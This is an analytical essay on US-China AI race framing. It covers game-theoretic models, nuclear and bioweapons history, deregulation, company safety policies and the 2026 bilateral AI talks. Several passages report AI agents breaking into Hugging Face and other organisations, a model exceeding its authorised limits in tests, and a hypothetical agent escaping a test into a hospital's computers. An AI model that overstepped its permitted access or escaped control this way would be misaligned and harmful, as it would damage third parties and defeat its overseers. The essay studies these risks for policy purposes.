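Something similar happened with the atomic bomb. Many of the scientists who worked on it feared that Germany would build one first, and this fear helped to start the project. The fear was mistaken, as Germany had given up by 1942 on building a bomb during the war. The Americans continued the project after Germany surrendered, and tested their bomb two months later, in July 1945. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller had raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations showed that it would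 not, but some scientists were still worried when the test took place.

*Against racing to AGI*, by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, also focuses on self-fulfilling races. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma, then lower the value of racing because of its catastrophic risks and because the winner may not gain lasting dominance. In their revised table, if the rival doesn't race, a state gets 3 whether or not it races. If the rival does race, the state gets 1 by racing and 0 by not racing. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. Strictly speaking, that is right, but on these numbers racing is never worse than not racing, and it is better whenever there is any chance that the rival will race.

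Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case therefore also depends on whether a state's racing makes its rival more likely to race. Suppose China would race with a probability of 90% if America did, but only 50% if America held back. Racing would then be worth 1.2 to America and holding back 1.5. If China's chance of racing were 90% in both cases, racing would still be worth 1.2, but holding back would be worth only 0.3. Their argument would be stronger if losing control of AI were much worse than living under a rival's dominance, a possibility they leave aside.

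### The case for racing

The models also contain a good argument for trying to get ahead, because a large lead can make the leader more cautious. In *Racing to the Precipice*, when capabilities are public, the winner becomes more careful as its lead grows, and it can take every precaution if its lead is at least e. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a leader far enough ahead to have an 88% chance of winning when both states pause prefers to pause if its rival does, however mild a catastrophe would be. The state behind prefers to pause with the leader only if C is at least 3.6.

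Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* that America could "cash in" part of a healthy lead to "get safety right", in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote. Doing so would be most valuable during an intelligence explosion, when AI systems rapidly improve their successors. A country nine months ahead could spend three months testing and correcting its systems and still be six months ahead, but a country two weeks ahead would fall behind if it did the same. Aschenbrenner also thought America could use its position to negotiate an international safety regime.

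Dario Amodei's plan for a coalition of democracies, in "Machines of Loving Grace", also depends on a lead, which he hoped would give them "robust military superiority". The idea that such superiority would bring peace has an older theory behind it. The political scientist A.F.K. Organski argued that war is less likely when one side is clearly stronger, because the weaker side would be foolish to attack and the stronger one can get what it wants without fighting. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, which criticizes racing, counts this theory among the intellectual foundations of those who favor it.

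A less careful rival might also win if the careful one holds back. Katzke and Futerman, who oppose racing, give an example in which the US government sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. China building it would lead to either loss of control or Chinese military dominance. A US government that considered those outcomes equally bad would build superintelligence, despite the risk to humanity. This would be true even if China were no more careless than the United States, as long as it was likely enough to go ahead.

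Faster progress might help researchers make AI safe. They can learn only so much about superintelligence from weak models, and stronger models could do some of the research. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both published safety plans that rely partly on AI help with this research. If AI is going to cure diseases, delay would also mean more people die of them, so a supporter of racing can reasonably ask critics to count those deaths.

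### Would a lead really buy safety?

Racing for a lead may take away more time for safety work than the lead provides. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if racing doubles the speed of AI development, researchers have only half as long to study and use each generation of models before the next arrives. Suppose America could reach a dangerous level of AI in four years at a normal pace or two years by racing, and that racing gave it a six-month lead to use for safety work. Its researchers would have two and a half years instead of four. But the argument depends heavily on what the rival would do. If China would have reached the same level in two and a half years anyway, America's slower schedule would not have delayed the danger.

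The leading country must also be willing to use its lead to slow down. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumed Washington would make safety an important goal, whereas Trump's administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intended. Trump refused the slowdown that AI executives proposed in September 2026, when the best American models were probably several months ahead. He may not have believed the danger was close enough to justify one, and a later president might decide differently. But an official who justifies the race by the need to stay ahead will find it hard to say when the country is far enough ahead to stop.

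Testing helps only if a government can act on the results. Tests achieve little if they show that a model is too dangerous to develop further but the country continues because its rival might overtake it. Aligned AI, which does what its operators intend, would not remove every danger either. A government could use it to seize permanent power, or a frightened rival could go to war to prevent that. These are political problems, and faster AI development doesn't by itself speed up negotiations or legislation.

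### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence also imply that the race would be extremely dangerous. Supporters of a race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If so, America's rivals would see an American project as a threat to their survival. They might attack its data centres before it was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of avoiding nuclear retaliation.

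America could avoid this danger if its rivals didn't understand what superintelligence meant, but then they wouldn't be racing. It could try to keep the project secret, but enormous data centres that use a great deal of electricity would be difficult to hide. Or its rivals might hold off because they thought they could win themselves. In that case, the race would be close, and America would not have the comfortable lead that was supposed to provide safety.

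The second part of the argument is about loss of control. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely it is, but they argue that the risk is greater if the racers' assumptions are right. Losing control of a system that could overpower every army would be catastrophic. Such a system would also probably need to improve very quickly to become so much stronger than its rivals, which would leave little time to develop ways to control it. They add that even a successful project could end democracy in America, which the race was meant to protect from China, because it would give a few people in one company or agency a decisive advantage over the rest of the country.

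The argument works well against Aschenbrenner, who accepts its assumptions, but is much weaker against most American strategies. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that the dominant view in Washington is that America should keep a general technological advantage, and that this need not involve racing to superintelligence. The argument therefore need not apply to those of Trump's advisers who mainly want the world to use American technology.

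Critics of racing also disagree about how likely a preventive attack is. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over a rival's apparently harmless data centres. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba, and that an obvious intelligence explosion might alarm a rival just as much. Some strategists hope to use this fear of attack as a deterrent.

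### Three ways to lose

Rendall and colleagues argue that a country that starts an AI race may lose it, provoke a war, or help create AI that nobody can control. They count being overtaken as a danger of racing, although it is usually a reason to race. Public evidence suggests that China isn't trying to reach superintelligence first. If so, an American race could give China a reason to try, and China might win.

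Racing could lead to war through confusion as well as deliberate attack. Governments can't count or compare AI capabilities as easily as missiles, so two countries could each believe they were stronger and fight because of it. Both might also hand more military decisions to AI to save time in a crisis, leaving people less time to notice a mistake. Taiwan adds to the risk because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims the island.

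Rendall and colleagues apply the "unilateralist's curse" to loss of control. When several groups can each do something dangerous, the least cautious one decides what happens. If five laboratories each independently have a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that a dangerous system is safe to build, the chance that at least one makes that mistake is about 41%. A survey Rendall and colleagues cite found 72 projects working on AGI in 37 countries in 2020, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of the projects had no realistic chance of building AGI first, but cheaper computing could bring more of them into contention.

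This argument can also support racing. If the least careful developer determines the outcome, one careful country may not help much by slowing down unless others do too. For that reason, Rendall and colleagues recommend cooperation and sharing safety research. Their argument is a stronger case against an all-out race than for one country slowing down alone.

### Do leads last?

AI knowledge may spread too quickly for any lead to become decisive. Rival companies can train their models on a leader's outputs, hire its researchers or read what it publishes. Foreign spies can steal the trained model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which only the top level would stop the best-resourced state hackers. They report that AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three. The Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union even though it was far more secretive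 than any AI company.

Katzke and Futerman also cite an argument by Miles Brundage and Grace Werner that catching up is easier than leading. Each improvement at the frontier may take more data and computing power than the last, while followers can copy what worked. The lead needed for dominance may also be large. A country with the best future AI might easily defeat one using today's models, but not one whose models are only a few months behind. Katzke and Futerman add that a rival that spies successfully will keep up, while one that fails will have more reason to attack.

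Rivals can copy knowledge faster than they can build the data centres needed to use it, however. China has far less computing power than the United States, so a stolen model would be less useful to Chinese developers than to the Americans who built it. Companies could also improve their security. And if AI began to improve itself very quickly, the leading developer might get too far ahead for anyone to copy its work in time, although that is also when it would be most likely to lose control of its AI.

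If leaks prevent America from keeping a decisive lead, they probably prevent China from keeping one too, so coming second would be less terrible than the race framing suggests. But leaks also make it more likely that a careless company will get a dangerous model built by a careful one. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, consider whether a leader could share other discoveries with a rival that agreed not to pursue the most dangerous technology.

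### Which disagreements are about facts?

Much of the dispute is about facts that researchers and intelligence agencies could investigate.

| Question | Racing looks safer if | Racing looks more dangerous if |
|---|---|---|
| How long would a lead last? | Long enough to finish the safety work | Rivals copy or steal each advance within months |
| How hard is alignment? | Advanced models help solve it quickly | It needs years, or political changes as well |
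| How careful is the rival? | It takes far fewer precautions | It is about as careful as the leader |
| Would the rival race anyway? | Yes, whatever the leader does | Only if the leader starts |

The evidence so far is strongest on the size of the lead, which most estimates from 2026 put at four to nine months. Nobody knows whether that is enough, because it is unclear how long alignment would take. The evidence on which country is more cautious is mixed. DeepSeek's models had much weaker safeguards than American ones in CAISI's tests, but Zhipu delayed a release for safety testing, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. None of this shows how either country would behave if it thought superintelligence was a few months away. The hardest question is whether China would race anyway, because the answer may depend on what America does while trying to find out.

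The disagreement is partly about values. Two officials could agree on every row of the table and still differ on whether a 10% chance of human extinction is worse than a 50% chance of Chinese dominance. Arthur Compton, a leader of the atomic bomb project, faced a similar question when his colleagues discussed whether a test might burn up the atmosphere. Katzke and Futerman quote him as answering that it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

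## Has race framing made AI development less safe in practice?

Race framing has probably helped to loosen American AI policy, but there is little evidence that it has made AI development less safe. For that to be true, talk of a race must first have changed American policy. Then the policy must have changed how companies build AI, or the talk must have changed what China does, and the result must have made catastrophe more likely. None of these steps is supported by strong evidence that events would have gone differently without the race framing.

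| Step | Best evidence for it | Main doubt | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race language changes American policy | Officials cite the race when they override state laws or refuse a slowdown | They had other reasons, which may have been enough | Moderate |
| Policy changes what developers do | The White House helped stop a Utah safety bill | Companies mostly respond to one another, and several paused in 2026 | Weak |
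| American language changes what China does | People who work on AI safety in China say it hurt their cause | Official Chinese safety documents became stronger afterwards | Weak |
| These changes raise the risk of catastrophe | Formal models and two historical cases | Nobody has measured the risk | Very weak |

### The revocation of Biden's order

Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, describe the race with China as central to Trump's turn towards deregulation, which began when he revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI. Biden's order required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government (Defense One, 2024). It relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets presidents direct private industry for national defence.

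Trump had promised to cancel Biden's AI order at a rally in Iowa in December 2023, more than a year before DeepSeek released R1. He also promised to ban the use of AI to censor Americans, according to The Washington Times (2024). In its July 2024 platform, the Republican Party complained that the order held back innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". The platform discusses China at length under trade, but not under AI. Trump's replacement order, the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), promises global dominance and an end to "ideological bias" in AI systems, and doesn't name China or any other rival.

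The Washington Examiner reports that some opponents of Biden's order used the race argument, warning that the order could cause the United States to lose its dominance over rivals such as China. But Trump had enough other reasons to revoke the order that he would probably have done so anyway.

Revoking Biden's order also did less immediate damage than critics sometimes suggest. An advocate for AI safeguards told Fortune (2025) that within days federal agencies froze the work they had begun under the order. But even GPT-5 probably fell below the order's reporting threshold, and developers kept voluntarily giving the government models to test. The main loss was a legal duty to report, which would have covered more models as they grew.

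### Overriding state laws

Officials have used the race argument much more openly against state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. The Senate rejected the ban almost unanimously, and another attempt in Congress failed in the autumn, according to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025).

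Trump then acted alone, signing the White House order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* on 11 December 2025. It describes "a race with adversaries for supremacy" and concludes that American companies must be free of "cumbersome regulation" to win it. The order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the most onerous ones. States with laws on that list could lose some federal broadband money. The order also proposes legislation to override state AI laws, with exemptions for laws on child safety and on states' own use of AI.

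The race is only one of the reasons Trump gives in the order. He also makes three complaints that would make sense even if China had no AI industry: that companies would have to follow 50 sets of rules, that some states regulate beyond their borders, and that a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination might force models to give false answers.

The policy did have effects. The best example of federal pressure helping to stop a rule aimed at the hazards of advanced AI is a Utah bill. It covered developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and placed the heaviest duties on those with at least $500 million in annual revenue. It would have required developers to publish safety plans and report safety incidents within 15 days, and allowed whistleblowers to sue. In February 2026 White House officials wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that they were "categorically opposed"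 to the bill and considered it "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had passed a House committee without dissent, but then died in the Senate.

Colorado is a weaker example. The state replaced its AI law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, objected that the new version drops important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). But the old law mainly addressed unfair treatment in decisions such as hiring, so the change probably has little effect on catastrophic risk.

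Other states went ahead. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law despite an industry request for a veto, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that the Utah bill's Republican sponsor unseated a state senator in a primary that June and plans to bring his bill back. By the end of November 2026, Congress had not passed a law to override the states. Democrats won both chambers that month, and Lau and colleagues report that a co-author of the leading House bill was rewriting it to override only state laws weaker than the federal one.

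### The refusal to slow down

When the heads of leading AI companies called for a slower pace in September 2026, Trump cited China as a reason to refuse. He told reporters in Ireland that America was ahead and he wanted to keep it there, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). Two days after Amodei's essay, he posted that there was a conspiracy against AI and data centres, and that only China was happy about it.

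Trump also denied the danger. Amodei had warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Garekar reports that Trump called the idea "a hoax" in a phone call to a conference where Nvidia's Jensen Huang was speaking, and said robots would not take over the world. If he believes this, he has no reason to slow down, with or without a rival, so his refusal to slow down is weak evidence that the race was the cause.

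The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, is a better example. He said he wanted technology companies to take the lead in making AI safer, but he opposed emergency legislation because "we will lose the race to China". The race argument seems to have been one reason he opposed a measure whose purpose he accepted, although he may also dislike regulation for the usual Republican reasons.

Companies didn't need Trump's permission to slow down, and his former AI adviser David Sacks told them to "go ahead". Sacks also suspected their motives, pointing out that they could face huge lawsuits if their products caused a serious cyberattack. But the companies lost the government's help with coordination. Amodei wanted democratic governments to agree on safety standards and negotiate with China. Altman agreed with him that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" and asked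 for the government's help with international coordination, according to the Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). A company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't, and companies that agree to slow down together may break competition law.

### What experiments show about framing

Experiments can test whether race language changes people's minds, because researchers can randomly assign who reads it. The best-known experiment on AI appears in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe. The polling company YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults for the study in June 2018. Everyone read that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. One group read only that. Everyone else also read one of three short articles,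 which argued that America should invest heavily to stay ahead, that an arms race was dangerous, or that both countries should use AI for the good of all humanity.

Participants then rated two policies. One was to spend more on military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was to work hard to cooperate with China, even if America had to give up some of its advantages. The article about staying ahead made no clear difference to either rating. The article about the dangers of an arms race reduced agreement with military spending by 27%, but did not clearly increase support for cooperation. Most people didn't see the policies as alternatives, since their answers to the two were almost uncorrelated.

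These results give little support to the idea that race language makes the public more hawkish. But even the comparison group had read that a race was beginning, so the experiment measured the effect of adding an argument to the race framing, not of the framing itself. Participants also read only one short article, whereas officials hear about the race for years.

Older experiments on cooperation found much larger effects. Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross (2004) had Stanford students play a prisoner's dilemma for money. With the same rules and payoffs, about two thirds of players cooperated in the first round when the researchers called it the "Community Game", compared with about one third when they called it the "Wall Street Game". The name predicted players' choices much better than their reputations did, which the researchers had collected from dormitory staff. Trainee pilots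 in the Israeli air force responded to the name in a similar way.

In a version of the game run by Tore Ellingsen and colleagues (2012), the name affected players who chose at the same time, but the effect disappeared when the second player could see what the first had done. The name apparently worked by changing what players expected from each other. If governments behave similarly, race language should do most harm when they can't observe each other's AI programmes. But students playing for small sums are very different from a national security council, and so are the players in the more recent AI race experiment.

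### What developers did

Competition affects how carefully companies work, but most of the competition they describe is with other American companies. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time testers had to check its newest models from months to days, and that people familiar with the tests blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient. That month it also reserved the right to adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That developer could be an American rival such as Google or xAI as well as a Chinese company.

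Anthropic went further in February 2026 by weakening its 2023 promise to stop developing more powerful models if it did not have adequate safeguards for them. Under the rewritten policy, which took effect on 24 February, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor. Such a lead may be rare, since Arbel and Tokson note that the leading laboratories change places on the leaderboards every month. The new policy therefore makes a pause much less likely when competitors are close, which is when formal models predict the most danger.

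Anthropic's policy change is good evidence that competition can weaken a safety commitment, but poor evidence about the effect of national race framing. Anthropic's closest competitors are American, so it could still decline to pause because of OpenAI even if every Chinese laboratory closed. The US government's race framing could matter indirectly, because each company has to worry about the others if the government refuses to coordinate a slowdown. However, Anthropic changed its policy seven months before Trump's refusal.

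Both companies then paused some of their work. OpenAI announced on 18 August that for two weeks it had stopped part of its reinforcement learning, in which models learn by being rewarded for success. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI began a broader pause in September. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, later reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

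These decisions count against the claim that a race makes pausing impossible. A two-week pause would use up only about 5% to 12% of a four-to-nine-month lead over China, and companies seem to have found that loss acceptable. But they paused after their agents had attacked other organisations, when they faced public pressure and possible lawsuits. OpenAI also began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after its largest training run resumed. The pauses show that companies will stop for a while after a serious failure, but not that they would stop for long or before anything had gone wrong.

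Government rules might have made AI developers more careful sooner. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that there is a race, but doubts that dropping safety rules would help to win it. He thinks dropping them makes sense only if a lead lasts, the rules cause serious delay, and being first adds more to security than losing the rules takes away, and he doubts all three. For example, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one on a popular public ranking fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025.

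That figure exaggerates how fast the lead disappeared, because the gap measured in months has stayed fairly steady. Abiri's argument about delay also relies heavily on research into environmental rules, which may not apply to AI. If safety rules hardly slow companies down, that may be because companies already do most of what the rules require, in which case removing the rules would do little harm. But removing some rules could do more harm. Reporting an incident within 15 days, as in the Utah bill, would be a small burden on a company but could help others avoid the same failure.

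### What American language did in China

The most direct testimony about China comes from the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, held just as the White House published its AI Action Plan. The China specialist Samm Sacks told Transformer that a Chinese participant at a meeting there complained about the plan's opening line, that the United States is in a race for global dominance. The participant said the line made things very hard for people in China who argue for safety guardrails. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, thinks the race framing "crowds out room for more meaningful policy and engagement".

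This account is plausible, since Chinese advocates of caution, like American ones, must answer colleagues who fear falling behind. But it is one unnamed person's remark, reported by someone who opposes the race framing, and people who lose an argument at home may blame foreigners for the loss. Ng's consultancy also has an interest in international safety work.

Chinese officials have complained more about American policy than about American rhetoric. At a United Nations meeting in July 2023, China's ambassador Zhang Jun accused "a certain developed country" of seeking technological hegemony, forming exclusive clubs and obstructing other countries' development. When American diplomats raised runaway AI in 2024, the Chinese delegation brought up export controls instead. If those controls are the real grievance, softer American language would achieve little without a change in policy.

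China has also loosened some of its rules. In July 2023 regulators dropped the draft's general licensing requirement from their final measures on generative AI, but kept security assessments and strict political controls. Abiri sees the change as the Chinese version of giving up regulation to win a race, though he admits that outsiders can only infer the motives of officials in Beijing. The change came two years before the Action Plan, so Trump's language can't have caused it, although American chip controls may have contributed.

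Events after July 2025 don't fit the claim well. At the Shanghai conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a new international organisation for cooperation on AI. Two months later, China released its revised safety framework, which had stronger language on loss of control. Chinese officials may have wanted to look responsible beside an American government that spoke of dominance, in which case American race language would have encouraged them to talk more about safety. The public evidence is too thin to show whether this safety language changed what Chinese laboratories do.

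### The bomb without a German rival

The Manhattan Project shows that a race can outlast the rival that started it. In November 1944, an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg that convinced its chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, that Germany was not close to having an atomic bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Los Alamos laboratory at the end of that year because the German threat had gone, but hardly anyone followed him. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory, testified in 1954 that his staff had never worked harder than between Germany's surrender and the use of the bomb.

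He also recalled great pressure to test the bomb before Truman met Stalin at Potsdam. The test took place on 16 July 1945, the day before the conference opened. Officials did not warn nearby residents, and radioactive fallout drifted over farms and ranches. The deadline came from diplomacy with a new rival, which fits the idea that people used to racing will find someone else to race against. Rotblat later recalled that General Leslie Groves, the project's director, had said as early as March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets.

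But America was still fighting Japan, which is enough to explain most of the hurry. Carelessness also continued after the war. In August 1945, days after Japan announced its surrender, the physicist Harry Daghlian received a fatal dose of radiation while working alone at night with a plutonium core. Another physicist, Louis Slotin, died after an accident with the same core in 1946. Neither man was under a wartime deadline that forced him to take risks, so habit and overconfidence may have mattered as much as competition.

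### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then secretly expanded its programme behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote that he had believed the Americans were secretly doing the same. But President Richard Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969. Alibek changed his mind only after visiting American sites in December 1991.

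In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The plant was part of a programme sustained partly by a false belief about a rival. According to Alibek's second-hand account, workers had removed a clogged filter and the next shift started the machinery without replacing it. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the military cause until 1992.

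American deception may have encouraged that belief. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, reported in 2000 that the FBI had used double agents to convince Moscow that the United States still had a secret biological weapons programme. If so, this is one of the few cases where misleading a rival about a race may have made the rival more dangerous. The Soviet programme also had other causes, since it gave leading biologists money and modern laboratories. Its secrecy made accidents harder to prevent and treat.

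People who favour racing can also cite the history of biological weapons. Nixon openly gave up these weapons, yet the Soviet Union expanded its own programme. One country's restraint did not make the other safer, because neither could inspect the other's laboratories and Soviet leaders did not believe the United States had given them up.

### Benefits of the race framing

The race framing has also produced measures that may reduce risk, such as export controls. If these controls delay powerful Chinese models with weak safeguards by even a few months, defenders have longer to prepare. But they have also given Beijing a reason to distrust American safety proposals, and no study has compared the two effects.

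Laboratory security is a more straightforward benefit, since both framings support it. When the NSA created its AI Security Center in 2023, the agency's director, Paul Nakasone, said that America should not take its advantage in AI for granted. Fear of Chinese theft has given officials and companies a reason to spend money on protection that fear of accidents might not have. It is less clear how much safer the models are. Arbel and Tokson argue that companies' defences are often too weak to stop foreign state hackers, and that the pressure to move quickly makes this worse.

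The race framing has also helped testing somewhat. CAISI kept its staff and its agreements with developers under a government that disliked the word "safety", partly because it could also report on Chinese models. Its evaluations of those models provided some of the best public information about weak safeguards. But CAISI's budget is small, so the race framing has done much more to justify the centre's existence than to fund its work.

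### Has the level of risk changed?

Nobody can say how much the risk has changed, partly because governments have never agreed how much risk from AI is acceptable. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) contrasts this with nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, proposed that the risk to the public from a nuclear plant should never exceed about 100 deaths a year per million people, and regulators can compare a design with a number like that. The paper argues that AI companies and some AI safety organisations have used the supposed arms race to justify military systems that would fail such traditional standards.

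Khlaaf and Myers West make a reasonable case that the race argument is being used to justify looser safety limits, and the Pentagon's preference for speed supports it. But Starr developed his methods for assessing risk during the nuclear arms race, so competition with a dangerous rival did not stop engineers from setting strict limits. Khlaaf and Myers West also focus on military systems that fail or that an enemy exploits, which could kill many people without threatening civilisation.

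The incidents of 2026 don't settle the question either. AI agents broke into more systems that year than ever before, but they were also more capable, and companies were running far more of them. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills, which a cautious developer would also want to run. To blame the race framing, investigators would need to find that someone had skipped a precaution because of competition with China. Internal emails, test schedules and managers' reasons for release dates could show this, and Congress will have the power to ask for them when it investigates the companies in 2027.

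## Can governments compete over AI and manage its hazards together?

Governments can compete over AI and manage its hazards together, and by November 2026 the United States and China had begun to do so. But they have agreed only on steps that don't slow either country down: talks, a channel for reporting incidents, and an unwritten understanding about AI in military decisions. The United States and the Soviet Union also began with measures that required little sacrifice, and they took decades to reach agreements that limited their weapons.

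### How the Cold War rivals did it

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the American government took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. The Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, later recalled that his embassy sent urgent cables through Western Union, which collected them by bicycle. Eight months later the two governments agreed to set up the hotline, a direct teletype link. In August 1963 they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Kennedy, who had campaigned on the missile gap, approved both agreements.

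Fear of another crisis helps explain why the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit nuclear testing in 1963, but earlier work by scientists also helped. In the summer of 1958, experts from both sides spent seven weeks in Geneva working out how to detect nuclear explosions. They could detect tests in the open air from far away, but underground tests were easy to confuse with small earthquakes. The Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil and the Soviets offered two or three, so the treaty left out underground tests.

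| Agreement | Years after the first Soviet bomb | How each side could check |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | 14 | Nothing to check except that the line worked |
| Partial test ban, 1963 | 14 | Air samples, seismographs and satellites |
| Notice of nuclear accidents, 1971 | 22 | Mostly trust |
| First limits on missiles, 1972 | 23 | Spy satellites |
| Ban on intermediate-range missiles, 1987 | 38 | Inspectors at missile sites |

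None of the first four agreements ended the race, but the two countries did reduce one hazard that neither wanted. Both tested more weapons after 1963 than before, and the Soviet arsenal kept growing until the mid-1980s. But because almost all the later tests were underground, much less radioactive fallout reached people's food and bones.

Limits on AI are harder to check than limits on missiles. A satellite can photograph a large data centre, but it can't show whether the chips inside are serving customers or training a dangerous model. A government could also copy a finished model onto a few disks. Agreements that need no checking, such as a hotline, are therefore the easiest to start with.

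### From Geneva to Washington

Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI when they met in Woodside, California, in November 2023. Their delegations met in Geneva the following May, but the talks stalled when the Chinese side changed the subject from runaway AI to export controls. Biden's adviser Jake Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". The suspicion was understandable, since Washington was already restricting China's supply of chips.

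In November 2024, the two presidents met in Peru and affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Either country could still use AI to detect missile launches or advise a president on how to respond, so the agreement was narrower than the Los Angeles Times's description of it as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. Even so, Sullivan called the agreement "a breaking of the seal".

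The dialogue then lapsed until Mythos appeared. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, a senior official told reporters that the White House wanted a channel with China on AI, like those it had on other sensitive subjects. The two sides signed nothing, according to Stan (2026) in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, as Seth (2026) reports in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*.

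Three months later, Bessent led the American side in talks about the hazards. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN, reports that he chaired the first dialogue in September with He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) says the talks were part of the two countries' trade consultations. Two years after Geneva, China had accepted an agenda that included loss of control. Bessent said the two sides had discussed AI agents that behave in uncontrolled ways and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق* (2026).

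At the end of Xi's visit to Washington on 25 September, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for incidents. Beijing confirmed both the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses Trump's term, "super intelligence". Neither statement commits anyone to limit a model or delay a release.

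Trump discouraged expectations of anything beyond a communication channel. He told reporters that America led by at least a year and that he was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, though most measurements put the lead at four to nine months. Before the summit, he had written that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

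Bessent was more ambitious in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. He said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. The September statements had not mentioned testing. Bessent also said both countries should "harbour no illusions" about their differences.

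### How an incident channel would work

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test at an American company and gets into a Chinese hospital's computers. The company would have to detect the escape and tell the US government, which would decide whether the incident was serious enough to report. American officials would then notify Beijing, ideally with enough technical detail for the hospital to find and remove the agent. They would also explain that the intrusion was an accident, because Chinese officials might otherwise take it for an American attack.

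China technology specialist Paul Triolo told the American government broadcaster VOA that an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country would likely trigger a notice. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold could produce so many notices that officials stop reading them, while under Chan's a warning might arrive only after patients have been hurt.

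Melanie Sisson of Brookings separates accidents in research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government has good reason to report an accident, since staying silent could make it look guilty, but little reason to report an attack by its own hackers. If criminals stole a model and used it against two countries, however, each would benefit from the other's information. Sisson thinks the leaders of both countries should be told quickly about any incident that affects nuclear command systems.

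Triolo notes that both governments would first need to require large AI companies to report serious incidents at home. The United States has no such federal rule. California gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, but the companies report to state authorities. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, although regulators did not write that rule with uncontrolled AI in mind.

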